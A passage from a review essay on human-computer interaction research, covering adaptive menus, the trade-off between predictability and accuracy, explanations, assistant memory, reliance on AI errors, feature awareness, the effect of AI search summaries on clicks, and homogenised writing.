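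The test with real people was small and less encouraging. Eight people used four kinds of menu, including a fixed one with items already ordered by how often they would be needed. When a few items accounted for most selections, people took 1,513 milliseconds per selection with the fixed menu, 1,760 with an adaptive split menu and 1,817 with Hui and colleagues' menu. When all items were equally likely, Hui and colleagues' menu was faster than the split menu, at 2,913 milliseconds against 3,311, but the fixed menu was the fastest of the three at 2,335. As in Findlater and McGrenere's experiment, the fixed menu benefited from knowledge that no real designer would have.

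A fourth menu moved four random items after every selection. The simulation had predicted that each selection would take about 0.3 seconds longer than with the ideal fixed menu, but with real people it took 1.45 seconds longer. Hui and colleagues suspect that annoyance slowed people down. People may also stop trusting their memory of a menu that keeps changing, and check every item more carefully. Either way, adding up the delays from single moves seems to underestimate the delay from constant change.

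*Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) accounts for disruption in its simulated users. When a menu item isn't where a simulated user expects it, the user loses a fixed amount of time to surprise and then reads the rest of the menu more slowly. The software tests sequences of possible changes on these users, estimates the effect of each sequence over several sessions, and picks the best next step. It can always choose to leave the menu unchanged.

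Eighteen people tested the planned menu against two others, all with 15 items. Selections took an average of 2,162 milliseconds with the planned menu, 2,283 with a menu that never changed and 2,298 with one that sorted items by frequency. The planned menu was about 5 per cent faster than the unchanging one, a significant difference. Sorting by frequency did not speed up selection overall, and it made items below the top three especially slow to select. One participant described skipping down the frequency-sorted menu out of habit and then having to go back to the top.

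Some of the planned menu's advantage probably has little to do with planning. All the menus began in random order, which left plenty to improve, and the software could group related items. Participants noticed the groups and said they helped. A menu that a designer had grouped sensibly from the start would have been harder to improve on. Still, the contrast with frequency sorting fits the arithmetic above, since both menus changed between blocks of selections but only the planning software accounted for what people would have to relearn.

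### Screens built for a single request

A generative interface that builds a new screen for every request is an extreme case. The menu models were not designed for such screens, but we can infer from them that each new screen would disrupt almost nothing, because the person has no memory of where the controls are. Their expertise would also stay close to zero, so they would search at a novice's speed every time.

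This matters only for tasks that people repeat. With the invented figures from earlier, someone who uses the same screen every day would soon choose a control in 0.74 seconds, while someone who gets a new screen every day would still take 2 seconds.

People already know what a slider or a search box does, and that knowledge should carry over to a new screen if the system builds its screens from a fixed set of components, as apps that use Google's A2UI protocol do. However, they would still have to find the controls each time the layout changes.

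A change could slow a person most on a screen that is nearly always the same. Suppose an assistant rebuilds a weekly sales dashboard and puts the date filter in the same place nine times out of ten. By the tenth week the person knows where it is, and moving it to the top of the screen could slow them by 2.5 seconds, compared with about half a second if they barely knew the layout. But they would have saved more time than that on the earlier visits, so a mostly consistent screen is still better than one that is new every time. Saving the dashboard and reopening it each week would avoid the problem.

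So far, user studies of generated screens mostly concern first impressions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, built a system that answers a question with a small interactive web page. A language model plans the page's views and how each part responds to clicks, then writes the code. It also writes scoring criteria for that question and revises the page until the page scores 90 out of 100 or has gone through five rounds. This can take several minutes.

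Chen and colleagues had a model write 100 questions on ten topics, and paid raters to compare the generated pages with ordinary chat answers. The raters preferred the page for 84 per cent of the questions when the chat answers came from Claude 3.7, and for 69 per cent when they came from GPT-4o. Both models were already old when the work appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The comparison with Claude also somewhat favoured the pages, because about a quarter of Claude's answers had included interactive material or documents, which the researchers removed.

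The preference varied by topic. Raters chose the generated page for 93.8 per cent of the questions about data analysis but only half of those about advanced machine learning. Some liked how a page broke a complicated subject into steps. Others found the page needlessly complex for a simple question, or preferred chat because they already knew how it worked. The menu research would predict that last reason, since a chat window looks the same every time.

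In a second study, 76 people each supplied five questions of the kind they normally ask a chatbot. They preferred the generated page for 50.8 per cent of the 380 questions and the chat answer for 41.1 per cent, with the rest tied. The generated page's advantage was much smaller than in the first study, and this result is probably a better guide to everyday use. About 30 per cent of the participants chose the generated page for at least four of their five questions, and 18 per cent chose chat that often.

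Chen and colleagues asked which answer people thought was more efficient, but they didn't time anyone at work. They also acknowledge that their tests don't show how such interfaces perform in real-world use. Neither their studies nor the DOMSteer test followed people over weeks, which is how long it would take to see how much never becoming an expert slows people down. A direct test would give one group a saved copy of a tool they need every week and another group a version that the model rebuilds each time, then time both. If the inference from the menu models is right, the two groups would start out equally fast, but the group with the saved copy would be faster after a few sessions.

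## Does accuracy make up for unpredictability?

A designer can use either a simple rule or a machine-learning model to choose which buttons a toolbar should show next. A rule such as "show the last eight buttons used" is easy to understand but often wrong. A model may be right more often, but people can't tell why a button has appeared or what will appear next. If Shneiderman was right in 1997 that people switch off automation they can't predict, they wouldn't benefit from the model's better guesses. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues varied accuracy and predictability separately to find out which matters more.

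### A toolbar with random buttons

Twenty-three volunteers did much the same task as in the 2006 experiment with copied buttons, finding and clicking a pictured button in Microsoft Word. Every target was inside a pop-up menu, and sometimes a copy also appeared on an extra toolbar with room for eight buttons. People had to look across the screen to check this toolbar.

In the predictable version, the extra toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, and most participants worked out the rule. In the unpredictable version, the software changed the buttons at random to simulate the worst case, an algorithm that nobody can follow. The researchers chose the sequence of targets to make each version either 50 or 70 per cent accurate. Each participant made 60 selections with each of the four combinations. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

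| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Recent, 50% | Recent, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 196 s | 176 s | 199 s | 177 s |
| Correct suggestions used | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Useful" | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| "Frustrating" | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| "I knew when the toolbar would have what I needed" | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| "In control" | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy cut the average time from 197 to 177 seconds. People benefited both because the toolbar had the right button more often and because they used a larger share of its correct suggestions, up from 71 to 86 per cent. Eye tracking of 16 participants also showed that they looked at the extra toolbar first 79 per cent of the time when it was more accurate and 66 per cent when it was less accurate.

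Predictability had no significant effect on speed or on the use of suggestions. It may have helped people a little in deciding where to look, since they checked the toolbar in vain 34 per cent of the time when it followed the rule and 41 per cent when it was random. But a wasted glance takes so little time that the difference hardly affected total times.

Better accuracy and better predictability made people feel more in control by similar amounts. The random, 50 per cent accurate toolbar was rated 3.19. Improving its accuracy raised the rating to 4.27, and improving its predictability instead raised it to 4.41. People could do exactly the same things with all four toolbars, so these ratings measure only how in control they felt.

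Gajos and colleagues concluded that neither accuracy nor predictability can fully make up for a loss in the other, because they affect different aspects of satisfaction. The table partly supports this, because people rated the accurate random toolbar lower than the less accurate predictable one on knowing when it would help. But the conclusion covers only satisfaction. Unpredictability did not measurably slow people down, so there was no loss of speed for accuracy to make up. People also found the random toolbar at 70 per cent accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one at 50 per cent. Overall, the results support the opaque but accurate algorithm more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

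### What a wrong suggestion costs

The 20-point rise in accuracy gave people ten to twelve more correct suggestions per set and saved them 20 seconds, so each correct suggestion was worth about two seconds. A wrong one cost only a glance. A system's suggestions save time overall if its accuracy is higher than this:

- break-even accuracy = loss when wrong ÷ (saving when right + loss when wrong)

If the glance takes half a second, a toolbar that saves two seconds when it is right breaks even at 20 per cent accuracy.

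The loss depends heavily on the design. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find countries in randomly ordered lists of 50 names. The software highlighted four or eight names, and the right one was among them 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. One design kept the remaining names at their normal size, while the second shrank them to a sixth of their height and used a magnifying lens to enlarge those near the pointer.

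With perfect accuracy, people were slightly faster with the shrunken list because they didn't have to move the mouse as far. When the software highlighted the wrong names, they were much slower with it, and at the two lower accuracy levels they made 105 wrong clicks, compared with 42 in the ordinary list. A designer who expects the system to be right almost always would shrink the other items, but shrinking them makes each error more disruptive.

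Wrong suggestions also made the correct ones less useful. People took an average of 2.3 seconds to select a correctly highlighted name when the system was always right, and 2.7 seconds when it was right 60 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, nine of the 12 participants believed the system was wrong more than half the time. Some of this distrust may have come from the instructions, which described that condition as having "low prediction accuracy".

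Wrong predictions slow people down much less when the unpredicted items fade in. *Ephemeral Adaptation* (Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, 2009) tested 16-item menus in which three predicted items appeared immediately and the other 13 faded in over half a second. People were faster than with an ordinary menu when the predictions were 79 per cent accurate, and not significantly slower when they were 50 per cent accurate. Only 12 people used the less accurate version, so the experiment could have missed a small slowdown. People did take longer to select items the software had failed to predict, but these became legible early in the fade and were in their usual places.

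In a second experiment, with 24 new participants and predictions that were 79 per cent accurate, people were again faster with the fading menu. Coloured highlighting did not significantly change their overall speed, yet 12 participants liked it best, while eight preferred fading and four preferred the ordinary menu. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which kind of help saves them time.

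### From a toolbar to an assistant

The random buttons in the 2008 toolbar had no pattern to learn, but an AI assistant's mistakes usually have one. An assistant might handle summaries well but miscount things, for example, and a regular user could discover some of this. Real algorithms may therefore be more predictable than the experiment's toolbar. But people can also find patterns that don't exist. Many participants assumed that the random toolbar was trying to guess what they wanted.

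The comparison is weakest on the consequences of errors. Suppose an assistant saves ten minutes when it is right, but a mistake that nobody notices at first takes three hours to repair. The formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 95 per cent, so an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would waste more time than it saves.

People also knew immediately when the toolbar didn't have the button they were looking for, because they had a picture of it. Someone using an AI assistant can often see that a chart has the wrong title or that a draft misses the point, but they can't tell that a number is wrong if they asked because they didn't know the answer.

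Finally, the experiment took each person less than an hour. Over months, people might learn an assistant's weak spots, or they might get used to it and check less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, but they didn't always notice when they had stopped checking.

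### Goals that the software infers

Poppins, which builds small tools on the spot, depends on guessing what a person is trying to do. Its model lists likely goals and rates the importance of each from 1 to 10. The software uses the highest-rated goal to produce several candidate outputs and choose among them. In the evaluations, Poppins had only a single screenshot to work from.

Lam and colleagues tested the guesses with 205 people, who submitted 410 screenshots of their own work. The participants rated 77 per cent of the top goals as accurate or very accurate. In 66 to 71 per cent of comparisons, they preferred the feedback, tool designs and expert profiles that the model produced with a goal to those it produced without one.

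However, when people had to say which goal mattered most, either by choosing from three inferred goals or by writing their own, they picked the one with the highest weight only 43 per cent of the time. Many of the goals they rated as accurate must therefore have reasonably described the task without being what they most wanted. An assistant that acts on its top guess without asking would often work on a secondary goal.

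People wrote their own goal in only 2 per cent of cases. Typing takes more effort than clicking, so this doesn't mean the suggestions were 98 per cent accurate. In lab sessions with 17 people, Lam and colleagues noticed that participants quickly confirmed a goal unless it was clearly wrong. One participant said a suggested goal was something they needed, "but I just didn't know until I saw it".

People judged each goal only after reading it, so the suggestion may have helped create the preference it seemed to match, as can happen with a video feed. If so, part of the 77 per cent reflects how persuasive the suggestions were. Asking people to write down their goals first, and then comparing them with the model's guesses, would measure accuracy better.

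### Memories of earlier conversations

Assistants also personalize their answers using what they have stored about a user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Of these, 84 per cent were directly grounded in what the person had said, so by this measure the memories were mostly accurate. But ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of all the memories without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that people phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

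Users can view and delete these memories, but they can't easily predict what ChatGPT will save or when it will use it. The interviews in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) suggest that not knowing this can make people feel less in control. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports on 20 people who used ChatGPT to develop software. They generally liked personalization when it saved them effort, but one said they would disable the memory for some tasks now that they knew about it. This fits the toolbar results, where people could find a system useful and still feel less in control because they couldn't predict it.

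An accurate memory doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that drew on personal memories with answers that didn't. When the model was told to use memories sparingly, they preferred the personalized answer 43.3 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the other answer. The figure fell to 38.7 per cent with ordinary instructions and 34.6 per cent when the model personalized aggressively. A fact about someone can be true but irrelevant to their question. The equivalent of an accurate toolbar would therefore be an assistant that uses a memory when the person needs it.

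The best evidence on longer use is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations for one group, had a profile from a questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for the third.

People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or rate it as more competent or useful. Over days of repeated use, all three groups rated it higher on each of these and became more willing to take its advice. If the same is true of other assistants, people will trust them more over time even if they get no better at predicting what the assistants will do.

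On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to take advice than the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive that the chatbot seemed to know them. That can't be the full explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers also note that the personalized chatbots had different instructions, which may have changed the advice itself.

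After five days, the researchers tested over-reliance by having the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the third group. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

### Do explanations make a system predictable?

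If opacity is the problem, one remedy is to explain what the system is doing. Paymans, Lindenberg and Neerincx (2004), in *Usability Trade-offs for Adaptive User Interfaces*, tried this with a mobile video player that switched its sound, picture, subtitles and controls on and off to suit the surroundings. Eight of the 17 students had icons that showed which of these were active and, on request, gave the reason the others were not, such as noisy surroundings when the sound was off.

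The students with the icons understood the device better while watching the first of two videos, but they did worse on a test of predicting its behaviour. The test had ten situations, each with five possible responses by the device. Their score fell from 5.4 out of 10 before using it to 3.5 afterwards, while the other students' score fell from 4.7 to 4.2. Perhaps the students with the icons read them when they needed to and so had no reason to learn the rules.

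This is weak evidence that explanations harm learning, because the groups had only eight and nine students. The group with the icons also started with a higher score, so some of its fall could be chance. The paper reports that these students trusted the device significantly more, but it gives a p-value of 0.36, which is not significant unless it is a misprint for 0.036. The safer conclusion is that the icons made the device easier to use without making it easier to predict.

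A larger study found a similar gap. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people how a simple program had classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They then predicted how it would classify new sentences and rated how predictable it seemed. Some saw a coloured heat map of the words that had influenced each decision, and others saw the same information as a bar chart. People who saw the heat map rated the program as more predictable, but they were no better at predicting it.

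Schuff and colleagues also added random noise to the program's decisions for some participants. Those participants made worse predictions but didn't rate the program as less predictable. In the toolbar experiment, by contrast, 11 of the 23 participants remarked without prompting that the random toolbar was random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable.

The difference may be that everyone has an opinion about whether "I love the food at this place!" is positive. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the sentences and mistook it for an understanding of the program. In another of their tests, a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Intuition was no help there, and people's ratings did follow how predictable the system was. AI assistants mostly work in ordinary language, so their users are probably more like the people reading restaurant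 reviews. Users who don't notice that an assistant is unpredictable won't feel less in control, but they also won't be more careful.

Explanations from language models can also make people trust wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people decided whether to accept a model's answers that they could not check. They accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, when they saw the model's written reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. One format, a "dual explanation", did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the usual kinds seem to raise people's confidence more than their ability to judge answers.

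### Rare errors among mostly correct answers

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct modern counterpart to the toolbar experiment. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

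The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because they would make the tool seem less predictable. Like the toolbar study, this suggests that people respond more to how often a system is wrong than to whether its errors make sense.

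They didn't respond very strongly, though. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had bid what that chance was worth, they would have offered 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on how many failures they had seen. Bids would then have fallen by 20 cents between one failure and five, but they fell by only 6. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability could explain why bids were low, but such doubts don't easily explain why the difference between a 10 and a 50 per cent failure rate mattered so little.

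Participants in this experiment saw every failure during the demonstration, as people did with the toolbar. People often miss errors that are harder to see. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the recorded steps of AI agents, and the reviewers overlooked small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

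People also find it hard to reject a wrong answer from an AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the help made no significant difference, and people who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong one more often than not. The 122 questions were unusually hard, but they were also the ones where a person's independent judgement was most needed.

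Other evidence suggests that people can be too sceptical. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with a correct one. Because these percentages have different denominators, they don't show that scepticism was the more common mistake. The second figure rose above 10 per cent when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. People seem to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, which can mislead them when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

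Predictability could matter more for speed here than it did with the toolbar, because people can check fewer answers if they know where mistakes are likely. Suppose an assistant gives someone 20 answers, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes 100 minutes. If the person knows that the assistant makes mistakes only with dates, and four of the answers involve dates, they need only 20 minutes. If a second assistant made half as many errors but in no discernible pattern, they would still have to check all 20 answers.

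None of these experiments directly tests whether accuracy makes up for unpredictability. Anthis and colleagues propose varying how easily people can learn a tool's pattern of errors, which would be a good start. The errors would also have to be serious and hard to spot, since the toolbar experiment suggests that predictability saves little time when errors are minor and easy to spot.

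## What do people stop noticing when a system predicts them well?

When a toolbar's predictions improve, people look at it first more often and spend less time in the ordinary menus. This saves them effort, but gives them fewer chances to come across commands they have never used. Feature awareness, which is how much someone knows of the available options, including those they never use, tends to fall as predictions get better, and the usual interface tests don't detect this.

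### Testing what people know is there

Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, distinguished awareness from findability, which is how fast someone can locate a command they already know exists. They measured both in 30 people with little or no PowerPoint experience. Ten started with a full version of 260 commands and ten with a minimal version of only the 44 basic ones. The other ten could see the advanced commands, but each had a small "x" on it and didn't work. Everyone spent about 15 minutes editing a short presentation, then about 26 minutes on a harder task with the full version.

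After the two tasks, people took a recognition test that listed 20 real commands neither task had used and five invented ones, such as "Assign Slide Manager". They marked the commands they definitely remembered. Their score was the percentage of real commands they marked minus the percentage of invented ones, so someone who marked everything would get zero.

In the first task, people with the minimal version found PowerPoint's basic commands significantly faster than people with the full version did. But on the recognition test, they scored the equivalent of 3.1 out of 20, compared with 7.1 for people who had used the full version throughout. The group with the crossed-out commands scored 6.2, which was not significantly different from either.

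The gap persisted even after everyone had used the full version for 26 minutes. But the scores exaggerate how many more commands the full-version group remembered. That group marked 46 per cent of the real commands and the minimal group marked 36 per cent, a difference of two commands. The rest of the gap came from the invented commands, where the full-version group marked 10 per cent and the minimal group marked 24 per cent. People who had started with less on the screen were worse at telling what PowerPoint could do from what it couldn't.

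Wrong selections may explain part of the difference. They take time, but they also show people what else is in the menus. In the first task, people with the full version selected an average of 18.6 items while looking for the right ones, compared with 8.7 for people with the minimal version, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

Findlater and McGrenere expected the minimal group to be slower with the 18 advanced commands in the harder task, but it wasn't. They suspect that everyone had so much trouble finding the commands that a small effect of awareness would not have shown up.

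### Accurate menus that hide nothing

The 2007 experiment hid commands that the researchers had chosen. *Impact of screen size on performance, awareness, and user satisfaction* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2008) tested adaptive menus with 36 people on small and desktop-sized screens. These menus predicted what people would select and left every item available. The accurate menus helped people more on the small screen, but they also reduced awareness of the full set of items.

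In the lecture slides *Personalization*, Cisternas gives the accuracy levels as 50 and 78 per cent and adds that the smaller screen also lowered awareness. The gain in speed was less general than the loss of awareness. Findlater and colleagues report that the accurate menus beat ordinary ones on the small screen, where they saved a lot of scrolling, but that there was no evidence that simple split menus were faster than ordinary menus on a desktop. A desktop user could therefore lose awareness without gaining speed.

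The third experiment, which Findlater and McGrenere published in 2010, tested whether this slows people down later. According to Cisternas, 30 people each used ordinary menus and both kinds of adaptive menu on a large screen. After a training block, the researchers timed how long people took to select items they had not needed before. They also added three items to the ordinary menus so they would not be shorter than the adaptive ones. Findlater and Gajos report that high accuracy made people worse at new tasks, an effect that had not appeared in 2007. Some of the delay may come from a habit of checking the promoted items first rather than from not knowing the other items.

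Making useful features easier to reach can leave people less aware of the others, whether the software adapts by itself or users customize it. Findlater found this trade-off when she interviewed long-term users of a customizable program for her doctoral thesis, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*.

### Why the usual scores miss it

Most menu experiments tell participants which item to select, so speed tests can't show whether an interface leaves people unaware that an item exists. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells them which item they need. Someone who doesn't know that PowerPoint can space objects evenly will drag them into place by hand, and may be perfectly happy doing so.

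Users can also be satisfied with an interface that leaves them unaware of what a program can do. Nine of the ten people who started with the minimal PowerPoint said they would rather keep using it than the full version, although their group knew least about the program's functions. Their preference was reasonable, because the minimal version was easier to use. But Findlater and McGrenere cite a survey of 53 Word users in which many wanted their unused functions "tucked away" and many thought it important to be able to discover new ones continually. An interface can please people so much by hiding unused functions that they don't realise it is also keeping them from discovering new ones.

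### The prediction for AI

Suppose people take every correct prediction they see. Over 100 selections, they would have to look through the rest of the list 50 times with a menu that is 50 per cent accurate, and 22 times with one that is 78 per cent accurate. With an assistant that is 95 per cent accurate, they would have to look beyond its predictions only five times. If people learn about alternatives mainly when a prediction fails, they will learn less about them as assistants improve.

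They should also get worse at noticing a poor selection. A person who asks an agent for apartments and gets five listings can judge those five, but won't realise that a better kind of apartment is missing unless they know such apartments exist at that price. The menu experiments did not test this, because participants always knew what they were looking for.

The accurate menus reduced users' awareness even though every item was still there to read, so a shortlist, which leaves items out, could reduce it more.

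### Search pages with an AI summary

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on many search pages, usually with links to a few sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

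These searches weren't alike, however. Only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53 per cent of those with ten or more words, and a person who types a full question may want a quick answer anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data, controlling for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. The gap remained, though it was smaller for longer searches. The researchers rightly make no causal claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing a summary, so nobody can be sure of having controlled for them.

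Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left the search page unchanged for one group. For another, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. They then compared the groups on searches for which Google produced a summary, about 42 per cent of the total.

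| | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Pew Research Center: visits that ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by 38 per cent, mostly in searches where the summary came at the top of the page. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report a reduction of 39.8 per cent, with links inside the summaries accounting for only about 8 per cent of clicks.

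In both groups, more than 95 per cent of people said that they had seen no change to their search page or weren't sure. People whose summaries had been removed were as satisfied with their searches as people who still had them, and said information was just as easy to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the experience of searching. That may be right, but the menu research suggests that satisfaction scores may not reflect a loss of awareness. If they don't, equal scores can't show that the people who visited fewer sites missed nothing.

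Clicks are only a rough measure of awareness. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes loses nothing by not visiting three websites, but someone who asks how to treat a sore knee might read about two treatments in the summary and never hear of a third. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need something like the PowerPoint test. They could show people a list of real and invented treatments and ask which ones they had come across.

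The experiment suggests that the effect is limited to searches that show a summary. When a search produced no summary, both groups clicked about equally often, 0.63 and 0.66 times per search. So far, people seem to be skipping the results when they have an answer rather than forgetting how to use them. But two weeks may be too short for habits to change, and everyone had presumably seen summaries before the study began.

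The summaries also do not clearly draw on a narrower range of sites. In Pew Research Center's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supplied 15 per cent of the sources in summaries and 17 per cent of those in ordinary results. But people visit fewer sites. The summaries' effect may vary by site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which examines traffic to Wikipedia, contrasts its findings with other research that found a positive effect on engagement with Reddit.

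All this evidence compares summaries with no summaries. The prediction is about accuracy, and testing it would mean comparing better summaries with worse ones.

Many searches also end without a click for reasons other than AI. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68 per cent of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. That figure covers every kind of search, so it doesn't measure the effect of summaries.

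### Shortlists

A search summary appears above the usual list of results, but Google's AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation. Agarwal and Sen put a third group into AI Mode. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers' sites much less often than the group with the standard page. But far more people dropped out, and many installed other extensions to get the plain results back. The dropouts make the click figures unreliable, and people may have disliked the interface for many reasons. Still, they clearly noticed when the familiar page disappeared, whereas almost nobody noticed the loss of a summary.

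Shopping assistants also choose which products a person compares. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) studies this with an economic model. Without AI, consumers in the model look only at the products on one platform, because searching elsewhere takes too much effort. With an assistant, they still compare two products, though not necessarily the two they would have compared without it. With an agent, they skip the comparison and only approve or refuse the agent's choice.

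The model is a useful reminder that people without AI don't see every option either. Shoppers have always chosen from a small set that somebody else arranged, and an assistant might give them a better one. But the model assumes that the AI evaluates products by each consumer's true preferences, so we can't use it to learn whether people would notice a wrong selection.

The most relevant evidence is indirect. In the experiment on difficult questions that an AI had passed to people, those who saw the AI's wrong answer adopted it more often than not. People are probably no better at noticing a missing option than an error they can read. Other research, such as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), examines whether shoppers detect promotional bias in a chat assistant, but that is a different problem from a shortlist that is poor even though no sponsor influenced it.

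The prediction about shortlists is therefore mostly untested. An experiment could give people apartment shortlists of varying quality for a few weeks, then leave the best match out of one without telling them and record who asks about it. If the menu findings apply to shortlists, people who had been getting excellent ones would be the least likely to ask.

### Writing and ideas

A writing assistant also offers a selection of words, arguments or plots the writer might use. In 2020, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found that people who captioned images with predictive text wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. The keyboard in that study could suggest only the next few words, while current models can suggest the whole argument.

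Several experiments have since found that AI help makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises three of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people also came up with more similar ideas with AI help, although each person felt more productive.

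Anderson's result also shows why people can converge without being aware of it. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group converged because the model proposed similar ideas to different people. For example, if ten people each think of three ideas, they might have 25 distinct ideas between them. With an assistant, each person might list five, but if they are mostly the same five, the group could end up with only 12 distinct ideas.

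A menu that adapts to each user doesn't make users' choices more alike, since it promotes different items for different people. The menu research therefore predicts that each writer will consider fewer alternatives, while these experiments mostly measure how similar the writers' stories are to one another. In both cases, the person affected can't see the loss. A writer would have to read everyone else's stories to discover that theirs was typical.

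People do notice some of what they give up. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomized trial of essay writing in which heavy users of AI rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Their essays also formed a tight cluster on a map of the texts' meaning, apart from essays written without AI. Such maps show groups well but distort the distances between them, so this one can't be used to measure how large the shift was.

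Essays by people who only asked the model for advice, or used it much like a search engine, stayed closer to the human-written ones. This suggests that the amount of help matters. But people presumably decided for themselves how much to rely on the model, and those who cared most about their essays may have used it least.

Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. It also notes that most such studies compare text written only by AI with text written only by people. These comparisons show that the model's own writing is repetitive, but not what happens when a student revises a draft with its help. Similar wording also doesn't show that people's opinions have converged, because a writer can accept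 a sentence without being persuaded by it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites work on 880,000 texts in which the style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

### Assistants that show people something new

Assistants can also tell people about options they would never have found, as DOMSteer can when it labels an obscure button. The clearest evidence of wider exploration is Anderson and colleagues' finding that people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas. But there the assistant supplied ideas for a task with no single right answer, which is quite different from predicting the one item a person is about to choose.

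Findlater and Gajos proposed something similar for menus in 2009, software that predicts which unfamiliar features a person would find useful. It would have to aim for something other than accuracy, because promoting Print to somebody who prints every day is accurate but teaches them nothing. Suggestions of features they have never used will usually be wrong by that measure, but may still be worth having if one in ten saves them hours.

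Colleagues are another source of suggestions. In *Promoting Feature Awareness by Leveraging Collaborators' Usage Habits in Collaborative Editors*, Giannisakis, Alvina and colleagues note that people often learn about features by watching somebody else work, which is harder when everyone works remotely. They designed displays that show which features a person's collaborators use. In 18 interviews, people valued these for discovering features, though some users might feel micromanaged. Interviews can't show whether the displays would lead people to use more features.

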